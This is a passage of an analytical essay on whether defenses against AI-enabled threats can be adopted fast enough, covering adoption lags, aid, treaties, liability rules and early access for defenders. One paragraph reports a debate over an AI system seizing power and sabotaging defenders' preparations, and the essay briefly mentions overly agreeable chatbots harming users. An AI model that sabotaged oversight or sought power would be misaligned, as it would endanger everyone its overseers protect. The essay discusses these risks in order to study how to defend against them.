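| Invention of the defense | Adoption lag | At the old pace | Invention ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years before the threat | 10 years | 5 years early | Exposed for 8.5 years |
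| 15 years before the threat | 0.5 years | 14.5 years early | 1 year early |
| 5 years after the threat | 10 years | Exposed for 15 years | Exposed for 10.5 years |
| 5 years after the threat | 0.5 years | Exposed for 5.5 years | Exposed for 1 year |

In the first row, the defense arrives in time only if adoption speeds up at least two thirds as much as invention. If adoption does not speed up at all, the margin is used up once invention becomes 1.5 times as fast in the first row, or 30 times as fast in the second.

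Compression helps when the defense used to be invented after the threat. It removes 4.5 years of exposure in each of the last two rows, which is most of the exposure for the best-shot defense but less than a third for the weakest-link defense. As invention gets faster, the order matters less and the exposure window approaches the adoption lag.

These figures are illustrative and depend mostly on the ten-year lag. Doubling the original head start to 30 years would reduce the exposure only from 8.5 years to 7, while halving the lag would reduce it to 3.5.

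The formula also applies the same speedup to the threat and the defense, which is unlikely to be right if research that needs slow experiments speeds up less than research that needs only reasoning. Suppose that without AI the defense would arrive in 5 years and the threat in 20. If the threat is software, it might arrive ten times as fast, in 2 years. If the defense is a drug, trials might limit its speedup to a factor of two, so it arrives in 2.5 years. The threat then comes first, and even a half-year adoption lag leaves the world exposed for a year. If instead the defense is software and the threat needs laboratory work, the defense arrives in half a year and the threat in ten, so a ten-year adoption lag leaves the world exposed for only six months.

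### Two hundred changes in two years

So far, each defense has had the operators' full attention. In a compressed decade, many defenses would arrive at once, and the same staff would have to install them all.

Suppose a hospital can absorb 12 changes to its systems a year. If 200 changes arrive evenly over 20 years, it gets ten a year and keeps up. If all 200 arrive within two years, it has completed only 24 by the end of that time and doesn't finish the rest until 16.7 years after the first one arrived. If it handles them in order of arrival, the average change waits more than seven years. Adoption has become slower even though each change takes no more work than before, so a in the formula has fallen below 1.

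This is also an illustration, and it assumes that the hospital's capacity stays fixed, that all changes take the same effort and that none makes another unnecessary. The last assumption may be too pessimistic. If each new version replaced the previous four, the hospital could install only 40 of the 200 changes, which would take a little over three years. If 20 of the 200 are the most urgent and arrive at a steady rate, the hospital could also install each of those promptly and let the others wait, but its staff would have to know which 20 they are.

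Verizon's figures on software flaws suggest that fixed capacity is a realistic assumption in the short run. For every 100 known, exploited flaws in the first year, there were about 150 in the second. Organizations fully fixed 38 of the 100 in the first year and about 39 of the 150 in the second.

Similar measurements for whole societies are at an early stage. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) propose indicators of how well a country could withstand and adapt to advanced AI. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts their method to companies.

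Threats can also overlap. If a threat like the one in the first example used to appear every ten years and now appears every year, and each leaves the world exposed for 8.5 years, the world will eventually be exposed to eight or nine at once.

### Will adoption stay slow?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse make the case for a tenfold speedup of invention. Discoveries tend to get harder as a field advances, so they estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

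MacAskill and Moorhouse's case that people and institutions will lag behind rests more on history and common sense. New treaties, for example, take years to negotiate. Making decisions faster also has drawbacks. They quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the talks during the Cuban missile crisis and later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have led to a different and much riskier course.

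In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

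Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the risks of AI, like its benefits, come mainly from its use, not its invention. If so, slow adoption delays some harms as well as some protections. A hospital that does not let AI prescribe drugs cannot suffer from its prescribing errors, so the last hospitals to adopt AI prescribing are also the last to need safeguards against those errors. For accidents of this kind, the formula overstates the exposure.

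The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that expects much faster change, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of these people did not wait for their employers to approve the tools.

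Both sides can be right because they describe different participants. The most aggressive adopters matter for a best-shot defense, and for whether AI transforms a few laboratories, governments and armies. A weakest-link defense has to wait for the slower adopters, and the AI Futures Project accepts that there will be some. Even among lawyers, who have adopted AI quickly, 21% have not yet done so. If they adopted it at the same rate, reaching 99% would take more than two more years.

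A lawyer can also start using a chatbot in an afternoon without asking anyone, but installing a defense often means changing equipment that other people depend on. The AI Futures Project concedes that industry presents more barriers, especially where factories need new machinery, though it expects AI to help overcome them.

### Where AI agents could speed adoption

AI agents can do part of an operator's work. An agent could read a security warning, find the affected machines, write a patch, test it on a copy of the system and prepare the request for approval. The companies that used AI to patch thousands of their own flaws within weeks show that this can work where an organization controls its own code. It is much harder to find evidence that agents shorten the whole process for hospitals, utilities or small public bodies.

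How much this helps depends on which steps take the most time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes adaptation as a repeated cycle in which a society identifies a risk, evaluates possible responses, puts some of them in place and checks whether they work. Putting responses in place can be slow even when the evidence is clear. Measures against smoking took decades to put in place after its dangers became widely understood.

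Suppose the ten-year lag consists of two years to identify the risk, three to choose a response and five to install it. If AI makes the first two steps ten times as fast but cannot speed up installation, the lag falls to 5.5 years. Adoption is only 1.8 times as fast overall, and the exposure in the first example falls from 8.5 years to 4. Installation would have to take one year instead of five to eliminate that exposure.

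Vitalik Buterin thinks installation could speed up that much. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he criticizes a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI systems cover fields with factories by 2030 and then kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. He argues that if the strongest AI can build on that scale, the second strongest should be able to fit filters, sensors and germ-killing lamps in buildings by the same date.

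The objection is valid against any forecast in which only the attacker benefits from fast construction. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect robots eventually to build more robots and factories, with output doubling every few years or even months. But they expect this to start gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. Attacks that need only software could come earlier. Building owners would also have to let the robots in, and they might not understand why the ceiling has to be taken down.

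Buterin accepts that some defenses would be hard to spread so fast. He thinks it would be very difficult, for example, to get everyone a personal AI that warns them about manipulation. He suggests concentrating on the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions. This is easier because fewer people have to adopt the defense.

### Attackers have delays too

Attackers may also need time to turn an invention into a weapon. If that takes them M years, the exposure window is M years shorter. A three-year delay cuts the exposure in the first example from 8.5 years to 5.5.

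In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan note that attackers can skip the slow process by which organizations adopt technology. A criminal with a new hacking tool doesn't need approval from a procurement office or safety committee, and the PaperCut attacks show how short the delay can be. Biological attacks take longer because the attacker has to obtain materials and equipment and learn skills that are hard to pick up from written instructions.

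AI could also shorten these delays. If it halved the three years, the exposure would rise to 7. Defenders can make materials harder to get, for example by screening DNA orders. This lengthens M for every attacker who needs the material, including those whose plans nobody has foreseen.

Delays in construction would also slow an AI system that tried to seize power. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that such a system would need years to build physical infrastructure, so defenders with AI six months less advanced could still cope. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, thinks the defenders would probably lose, because the stronger system could find a strategy they had not thought of or sabotage their preparations. If he is right, installing protection faster would not save them, because it would be designed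 for the wrong attack.

### Adaptation buffers

Developers usually reach a dangerous capability some time before it is available to everyone. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this gap an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

The buffer ends because the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered to train an equivalent model for a tenth of that.

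Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually, anyone with enough land would come under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She therefore supports delaying the spread of a capability, but opposes trying to prevent it forever.

If the open-weight lag gives defenders an extra three months, the exposure in the first example falls only from 8.5 years to 8.25. A best-shot defense gains more, because a provider that can repair its own servers in a few weeks may finish before attackers get the capability.

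Toner also suggests starting the buffer earlier by forecasting dangerous capabilities before they exist. Suppose a defense is already available and takes ten years to adopt, but operators start only when they see the threat coming. If they start when a frontier model first has the capability, a three-month buffer leaves them exposed for 9.75 years. If they start two years earlier because they believe a forecast, the exposure falls to 7.75 years. In this example, the forecast removes eight times as much exposure as the three-month delay in access.

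But a warning is useful only if people act on it. By 2025, Toner thought the forecast that models could help novices make known pathogens was already clear enough that work on protection should begin. She recognizes that adaptation might fail if AI advances very fast, particularly if several new threats arrive at once. Operators would then have to divide a short buffer among several defenses, and some could still be unfinished when it ran out.

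### What to start first

If invention is about to speed up much more than adoption, starting early saves more time on adoption than on invention. With invention ten times as fast, a year of research today saves about five weeks of research later. A year of adoption today saves a full year later if adoption stays at its current speed, and four months if AI makes it three times as fast. Early effort should therefore go first to slow defenses that many operators have to install, while quick inventions that one capable actor can supply can more often wait.

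MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar example of work that can wait. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching by hand for more drug candidates now has limited value. But later AI cannot make up for lost years that a hospital needed to train its staff or governments needed to agree on a treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to remove rules that keep officials from using the best AI models, because such rules could delay everything else AI might help with.

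The argument applies most directly to defenses that already exist, because operators cannot adopt what nobody has invented. Against biological weapons, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest installing ultraviolet lamps to disinfect indoor air, stockpiling protective equipment and building systems to track new pathogens. Operators can also prepare for defenses that do not exist yet. A hospital that raised its capacity from 12 changes a year to 67 could finish the 200 changes within three years, whatever those changes turned out to be.

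Buterin prefers defenses that make everyone harder to harm over those that try to catch every attacker. He describes this as armoring the sheep instead of hunting the wolves. He estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, rapid detection and isolation by 3, and stronger immune defenses by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18.

Such a package may work even if not everyone adopts it. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and the defenses cut transmission by Buterin's factor wherever they are in place, the disease stops spreading at about 71% adoption. For a disease as contagious as measles, with 15 new infections per case, the figure is almost 99%. These are rough calculations that assume even adoption across the population. The same defense can therefore be a threshold defense against one disease and close to weakest link against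 another.

Some inventions also deserve an early start, because drug trials and other long experiments may not speed up much, and some threats may arrive before AI can invent defenses against them. Even when a capable actor could supply a defense quickly, it may not bother. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of delusions that other AI systems have encouraged.

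Slowing invention would also give operators more time. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. In the first example, halving the speedup of invention from ten to five would shorten the exposure by only 1.5 years. Postponing the speedup would help more. If the defense already exists and operators start adopting it now, a delay of about nine and a half years would let the slowest operator finish just as the threat arrives. The delay would achieve little if operators also postponed their preparations.

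Kapoor and Narayanan explain that preparing a whole society takes legislation, lasting funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American government has found this difficult. Restricting a few AI companies is simpler and puts the burden on those who create the risk. It is therefore tempting to spend the time on access controls, even though they may last only a few months and the preparations would remain useful afterwards.

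### The wrong threat, or a cheaper defense later

Early effort may go to a danger that never arrives. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, but this had not happened in the way they feared. The harm that overly agreeable chatbots did to some people, however, came as a surprise. They also argue in their 2025 essay that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have usefully prepared for industrial society, but would have wasted their time trying to predict computers.

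This is a strong argument against expensive defenses aimed at one distant threat. It is weaker against measures that help in many situations. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend such measures as "no regret" policies, including early-warning systems and technical expertise in government. Measures that limit the damage after an attack are often just as versatile. Bernardi and colleagues mention backup power for hospitals, which is useful whether a hacker or a storm cuts off the electricity.

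Later AI may also make adoption cheap, so anyone who adopts now may overpay. Suppose a defense costs an industry 10 today, and AI will cut that to 2. The threat has a one-in-four chance of being real, and the industry will find out whether it is before having to pay the lower price. Starting today would avoid all exposure. Waiting has an expected cost of a quarter of the sum of 2 and the harm suffered while the industry is exposed, so starting today is better only if that harm would be more than 38.

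Whether waiting makes sense depends largely on how quickly the industry can adopt the defense. If AI also makes adoption four times as fast, waiting leaves the industry exposed for one year, and harm during that year would have to exceed 38 to justify starting early. If adoption gets cheaper but no faster, the exposure lasts 8.5 years, and harm of about 4.5 a year is enough. A lower price is therefore not a good reason to wait when approvals, training or work that interrupts a service cause the delay.

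Operators can often divide the work instead of choosing one date for all of it. A hospital could survey its ventilation, repair the ducts and train its maintenance staff now, and leave the choice of filter until later. The hospital will have better air even if the feared pathogen never appears, and it can install a much better filter sooner if AI produces one.

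## Ways to make protection depend less on the slowest

An early start gives the slowest operator more time, but everybody still waits for that operator. Other measures do more to reduce this dependence. Somebody faster can do the work, or the others can pay for it. A market or network can admit only operators who have done the work, and the law can set a minimum standard. Developers can also let defenders use a new capability before attackers get it.

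### Let a few operators do the work

Google's Chrome browser installs its own updates, so users don't have to do anything. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) found that 97% of Chrome users had a new version within three weeks of its release, compared with 24% of Opera users, who at the time had to reinstall the whole browser to update. Customers of hosted services, as in the earlier email example, have nothing to install.

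Under a strict weakest-link rule, which operators move to such a provider matters more than how many do. If ten operators have independent lags that average five years, the last is ready after 14.6 years on average. If eight of them move to a provider that can install any defense within days, the other two still take an average of 7.5 years until both are ready, so moving 80% of the operators only halves the wait. In the earlier group, which has nine quick operators and one whose lag averages 32 years, moving just the slow one cuts the average wait from more than 32 years to less than six.

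Relying on one supplier's updates creates a single point of failure. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to network software from SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, while customers who put off updating were safer.

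Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose each of ten operators has a 5% chance of a serious failure each year, and so does a central provider that could replace them. If one failure anywhere harms everyone, the central provider cuts the yearly chance of harm from 40% to 5%. If each failure harms only the operator concerned, the expected number of victims is the same either way, but with the central provider all ten fail together and none can help the others. A provider can reduce this danger by sending each update to a small share of machines first, as CrowdStrike now does. Waiting a day or two between stages matters little when the alternative is a lag of months.

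Central control keeps slow operators from delaying protection, but it also concentrates power in whoever controls the updates. A company that can protect a million machines overnight can also disable them, spy on their owners or cut off a country that its government dislikes. Operators can protect themselves by keeping the right to refuse an update, but each one that refuses may become the weakest link again.

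An existing update channel can deliver a fix within hours or days, which is fast enough even in a compressed decade. Building one takes much longer. A hospital that moves its records to a hosted service has to sign contracts, transfer data and retrain staff, so it needs to start before the threat is close. Some defenses, such as air filters, can't use such a channel because they have to be physically installed.

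### Pay for the last participant

When cost holds back the slowest participants, the others can pay part of it. In an earlier example, ten operators each value a defense at 10, but adoption costs eight of them 4 and the other two 12. The two would each lose 2 by adopting, so a defense that needs all ten never works. Suppose each of the eight pays 0.75 into a fund, which gives 3 to each of the other two. If all ten then adopt, each of the eight gains 5.25 and each of the two gains 1.

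The eight could do this out of self-interest. In *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999) model a rich country that cares only about itself. Under best shot, it does the work at home and gives its poorer partner nothing. Under weakest link, it may do better by splitting its money between its own defense and its partner's, because any effort of its own beyond what the partner can match is wasted.

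A donor can give money or give the protection itself, such as vaccines or trained staff. *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) analyzed that choice, and *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) tested it on 140 students in New Zealand. The students played in fixed pairs, one rich and one poor. In each of 30 rounds, they could first make gifts, and then each decided how much to keep and how much to spend on a shared weakest-link good.

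In the more unequal pairs, the rich player had 8.25 units and the poor one 1.75. Without a gift, the poor player would contribute 1 unit and the rich player would match it, for payoffs of 9 to the poor player and 19 to the rich one. If the rich player gives away 3 units, more than a third of its wealth, both can contribute 3, and the payoffs rise to 25 and 27.

In theory, the form of the gift makes no difference here. A poor player with 1.75 units of money who receives 3 units of protection contributes nothing more and keeps the 1.75. If the gift is 3 units of money instead, the player has 4.75, spends 3 on protection and again keeps 1.75. The students behaved differently, as the average level of protection over the last 20 rounds shows.

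| Wealth of the pair | Predicted | Gifts in kind | Gifts of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 3 | 2.77 | 2.46 |
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 3 | 2.20 | 2.42 |

In the very unequal pairs, poor players who received money kept more of it for themselves than the theory predicted. When the players were closer in wealth, gifts in kind led to more waste because the two sides' contributions often didn't match. Each cell of the table includes only 10 to 18 pairs, so the difference is somewhat uncertain. Still, it may be better to send equipment and people to participants who have almost nothing, and money to those who are already doing part of the job.

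Governments have used both forms. Lei and colleagues mention the medical teams that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent to Asia during the 2003 SARS outbreak. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theory study of the COVID-19 response, notes that countries received masks and ventilators as well as money, and that some flew their patients abroad for treatment.

Aid can fail even when everyone would gain from it. Jayaraman and Kanbur point out that a recipient may spend the money on something else. The donor can attach conditions, but it must then be willing to stop paying if the recipient breaks them, even though stopping would weaken its own protection. Donors also have a free-rider problem, since each would like another to pay. The smallpox eradication campaign had trouble raising voluntary contributions, even though it repaid its cost many times over. If only the slowest participants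 get help, others may slow down to qualify.

Money can move within days, and specialists within weeks. When AI speeds up invention, the recipient's capacity to absorb changes is a tighter limit. A hospital that can absorb 12 changes a year gains little from money for 100, so an outside team that does the installation may help it more than a larger budget.

### Make staying out expensive

Countries began negotiating over oil pollution at sea in the 1920s. Tankers filled their empty oil tanks with seawater for the return journey and flushed out the oily water before taking on the next load. The early agreements limited how much oil a ship could release near the shore, but nobody could watch every ship. In the 1970s, governments instead required tankers to have separate tanks for the water.

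Barrett's chapter in *Cross-Cutting Issues* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006) explains that this worked because an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks, and a port can turn away one that doesn't. As more ports did so, tankers without the tanks became worth less to their owners. Tankers with the new design also became cheaper to build as shipyards built more of them. By November 2003, countries with almost 97% of the world's shipping tonnage had joined the treaty, and Barrett describes compliance with the equipment rules as perfect.

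The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, uses trade in a similar way by barring members from trading in these chemicals with non-members. A country that stays outside avoids the cost of replacing the chemicals but loses part of its trade, and once most of the world had joined, the lost trade cost more. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so the first members did not have to comply alone. From 1990, rich members also paid the extra cost of compliance for poorer ones.

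A threat like this has to hurt outsiders and still be worth carrying out for members. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat was worth carrying out because factories might otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty, which would have harmed members more than the lost trade did. Members of the Atlantic tuna treaty restricted trade with countries that overfished, but this hurt those countries too little because the treaty had only about 35 members, and they could still sell their catch at home or elsewhere.

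Both successes dealt with harm that adds up across many sources, oil spills in one case and ozone-destroying chemicals in the other, so an agreement that covers 97% of ships or factories achieves most of its purpose. In a strict weakest-link problem, where one careless laboratory can start a pandemic, the same coverage may be far from enough. The last holdouts may also be the ones that trade threats affect least, because they trade little or are already under sanctions.

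Treaties are too slow for a compressed decade. The Montreal Protocol gave countries 12 years to halve their use of the main chemicals, and a 1992 agreement to convert tankers to double hulls was due to be completed in 2015. Governments and companies can act faster by setting conditions on something they already control. The new American rules on DNA orders, which make federal research money conditional on buying from certified suppliers, take full effect less than a year after publication. A cloud company could start refusing to connect unpatched machines within weeks. Such conditions make operators more willing to install protections, but they do not make installation faster.

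### When enough adopters bring in the rest

Adoption by some participants can also make a protection worthwhile for the others, even with no penalty for going without it. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) shows how this could happen among airlines that transfer bags to each other. An airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to a bomb that another airline let through.

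*Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) uses the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie as an example. According to the paper, the bomb entered the system in Malta, on an airline with minimal checks. Staff in Frankfurt and London passed the bag on without inspecting it because they assumed somebody had done so at the start.

Suppose ten airlines exchange bags. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of losing a plane to a bomb in a bag it checked in itself. Screening removes this risk and costs 95, while losing a plane costs 1,000. Each airline that doesn't screen also has a 20% chance of passing a bomb to one of the other nine. If nine airlines screen, screening is worth 100 to the tenth, more than it costs, so the tenth screens too. If none of the nine screens, screening is worth only about 82 to the tenth, less than it costs, because a bomb from another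 airline may destroy its plane anyway. Kunreuther and Heal's formula gives the values for cases where only some of the others screen.

| Other airlines that screen | Value of screening to an airline (cost 95) |
|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 81.7 |
| 3 of 9 | 87.4 |
| 6 of 9 | 93.5 |
| 7 of 9 | 95.6 |
| 9 of 9 | 100 |

Once seven airlines screen, the remaining three follow in their own interest. Economists call this tipping. A subsidy can start it, and no airline needs the subsidy afterwards. If airlines join one at a time and each receives just enough to cover its shortfall, persuading the first seven costs about 53 in total, while paying for all ten would cost 950. A tax of 14 on every airline that doesn't screen would also work, and no airline would end up paying it. Heal and Kunreuther prove that the smallest group able to tip the rest is also the cheapest to persuade.

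If AI makes a defense cheaper, fewer participants need to adopt it before the rest follow. If screening cost 85 instead of 95, two airlines adopting it would be enough to get the other eight to do the same. At 80, every airline would screen whatever the others did.

Tipping helps least where the weakest-link rule is strictest. A bomb destroys one plane, but an intruder who gets into one computer may reach every other computer on its network. With the same numbers, protection is worth 80 to an owner when one other machine is unprotected, and 13 when nine are. If protection costs 95, the tenth owner buys it only after the other nine have, so someone has to persuade all nine before the tenth will join.

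Tipping is also impossible when participants can protect themselves completely. The Israeli airline El Al also screened the bags it received from other airlines, much like the landowner in Brooks's objection who builds a dyke around his whole plot. An airline that does this gains less from its own screening as others start to screen. The same is true of a fully effective vaccine, because each person needs it less when everyone else has had it.

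Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the International Air Transport Association, an industry body, could require its members to screen their bags and to refuse bags from airlines that don't. The association could adopt such a rule in months, but the airlines would still have to buy the scanners.

### Set a standard of due care

Courts can also make careless operators pay for the harm they do to others, but the wrong liability rule makes a weakest-link defense worse. Strict liability makes an operator pay for a failure however careful it was, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if its effort fell short of a standard of due care. Varian shows that a negligence rule can produce the best joint outcome in a weakest-link defense, but strict liability cannot be relied on to do so.

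Consider the company and the clinic again, which each gain 10 from a safe network. The clinic, whose effort costs 5 per unit, prefers to stop at 0.69, below the joint optimum of 1.20. Suppose the company has to pay the clinic 10 whenever the network fails. With P as the chance of success and x₂ as the clinic's effort, the clinic's expected payoff is

10·P + 10·(1 − P) − 5x₂ = 10 − 5x₂

The clinic gets 10 whether or not the network is safe, so it makes no effort. Under total effort this would do no harm, since the company should do all the work anyway. Under weakest link, the clinic's lack of effort leaves the network with no protection. Making each organization compensate the other does not help either, because the two payments of 10 cancel out and the clinic's effort returns to 0.69.

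Now suppose a court sets the standard at the joint optimum, x*, and the second participant meets it. If the first falls short, it has to pay the second's loss whenever the network fails. Its expected payoff is

v₁·P(x₁) − v₂·(1 − P(x₁)) − c₁x₁

where v₁ and v₂ are the two participants' gains from success and c₁ is the first one's cost per unit of effort. (Varian's paper has a plus sign before v₂ by mistake, but his next step is correct.) Write P′ for the extra chance of success from a little more effort. A further unit of effort then changes the payoff by

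(v₁ + v₂)·P′(x₁) − c₁

At the joint optimum, (v₁ + v₂)·P′(x*) equals c₁ + c₂, the cost of one more unit of effort from both participants. Each unit adds less than the one before, so P′ is larger below the optimum. There, the first participant gains more than c₁ + c₂ from another unit, and so more than its own cost. It keeps adding effort until it meets the standard, where its liability ends. It has no reason to go further, because the second participant's effort now sets the limit. The same reasoning applies to the second participant.

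The clinic's payoff would be −10 if it made no effort, −2.02 if it stopped just below the standard, and 0.98 if it met the standard. Varian adds that a legal standard helps participants settle on the best equilibrium, since it gives everyone the same level to expect from the others.

The clinic still has reason to complain, because only the company gains from moving to the joint optimum. If the clinic's cost were 8 instead of 5, the optimum would be an effort of 0.80. Meeting that standard would give the clinic −0.89, so it would do better to leave the network, which might mean closing. A standard therefore works best with payments to those who can't afford to meet it.

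Liability also requires proof of who caused the harm, and after an explosion an airline may be unable to show whose bag held the bomb. Kunreuther and Heal wrote in 2002 that they knew of no case in which a court had held one participant liable to another for failing to invest in protection. Insurance alone does not solve this problem. An insurer normally pays for its own customers' losses, whoever caused them, so it has no reason to reward a customer for making others safer unless it insures everyone.

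### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets a minimum standard for companies that sell software and connected devices. It entered into force in December 2024. Since September 11, 2026, companies have had to report flaws that attackers are already using, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Companies will then have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

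This resembles a negligence rule, with a regulator's fines in place of damages. But under Varian's argument, the standard should apply to everyone whose effort limits protection, and the Act covers makers of products, not the hospitals and schools that use them. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring automatic security updates by default where suitable, with a way to opt out. Volunteers who maintain open-source software without selling it are largely exempt, but companies that build such software into their products have to check it, which gives them a reason to help maintainers who are slow.

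The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closer to strict liability. For products put on the market after December 9, 2026, individuals can claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving that its maker was negligent. Varian's objection would apply if victims always got full compensation, because they would have no reason to protect themselves. The directive avoids this by letting courts reduce a claim when the injured person was also at fault, for example by failing to install an available update.

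Legal standards take years to apply. The Cyber Resilience Act allows three years between entry into force and full application, and lawmakers spent more than two years on it before that. If invention becomes ten times as fast, those three years would bring as much new technology as thirty years do now. A detailed list of required defenses would be out of date before it applied, but a general duty, such as fixing known flaws promptly, can cover threats nobody had thought of when the law passed.

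### Give defenders a head start

A developer can let defenders use a new capability before releasing it to the public. Anthropic did this in Project Glasswing, but reports of flaws soon far outnumbered patches. The head start ends when open-weight models catch up, which takes about three months in general and six to seven months in cybersecurity.

Detectify reports how many serious flaws its customers fix within 90 days, which gives an idea of what operators can do in that time. The other two columns assume exponential lags.

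| Sector | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed within 6.5 months | Time until 90% are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer brands | 46% | 74% | 11 months |
| Technology companies | 37% | 64% | 15 months |
| Public bodies | 8% | 17% | Almost 7 years |

Even these figures are generous, because operators can't install a patch until somebody has written it. If writing the patches takes half of a 90-day head start, public bodies would have fixed only about 4% of the flaws by the end of the 90 days. They might move faster if they knew an attack was coming, but many lack the staff.

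Giving every operator early access would not solve this, because keeping a powerful model away from attackers is itself a weakest-link task. If each organization with access has a 1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is 39% with 50 organizations and more than 99% with 500. The best candidates for early access are therefore organizations whose work protects many others, such as the makers of operating systems and browsers and the companies that run hosted services. They can find a flaw, fix it and send the update to millions of machines within the same three months. A small hospital gains more from that update than from access to the model.

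At present, the developer usually decides who gets early access. It may favor its own customers or country, and those it leaves out may face the new attacks unprepared. Published criteria or a government panel would make the choice fairer, but a panel that took two months to decide would use up most of a three-month head start.

Early access is one of the quickest measures to start, because a developer can begin it as soon as it decides to. But compression could also make it one of the shortest-lived, because rival models would catch up sooner. If they caught up in one month instead of three, public bodies would have time to fix about 3% of their serious flaws, while a browser maker could still update nearly all of its users.
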